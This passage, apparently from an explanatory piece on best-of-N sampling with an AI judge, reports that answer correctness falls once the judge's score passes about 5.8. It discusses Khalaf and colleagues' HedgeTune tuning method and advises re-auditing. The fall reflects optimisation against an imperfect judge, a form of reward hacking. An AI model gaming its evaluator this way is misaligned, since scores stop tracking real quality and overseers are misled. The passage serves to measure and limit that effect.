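| 8 | 6.1 | 31% |
| 16 | 6.4 | 27% |

Correctness rises with the judge's score until the score reaches about 5.8, then falls. The developer should stop at four drafts, or at two, which is almost as good and takes half the work.

The fall from 34% to 27% could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points. Confirming a fall of this size with 80% probability would take more than 500 questions. But the developer doesn't need to confirm it to stop at four drafts, because extra drafts cost money and there is no sign here that they help.

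If the fall in average quality is real, generating 100 drafts won't reverse it, because under Khalaf and colleagues' theorem average quality can change direction only once as the number of drafts grows.

The 34% is probably a little too high, because the developer chose the best of five results. A fresh set of questions would give an unbiased figure for four drafts.

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, needs only one sample of candidates with known scores and quality. It estimates the result for any N by giving more weight to candidates with higher scores. For N = 16, half the weight falls on the top 4% of candidates, which is only eight or nine drafts in a sample of 200. A developer using HedgeTune should therefore check extra drafts from the top of the ranking.

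The result applies only to the system the developer tested. A new generator, different reviewer instructions or a change to the harness could move the peak, so each calls for a new audit. The choice of test questions also matters, because questions with easily checked answers may be more familiar to the models than those the system will face in use, and the reviewer may judge them better.
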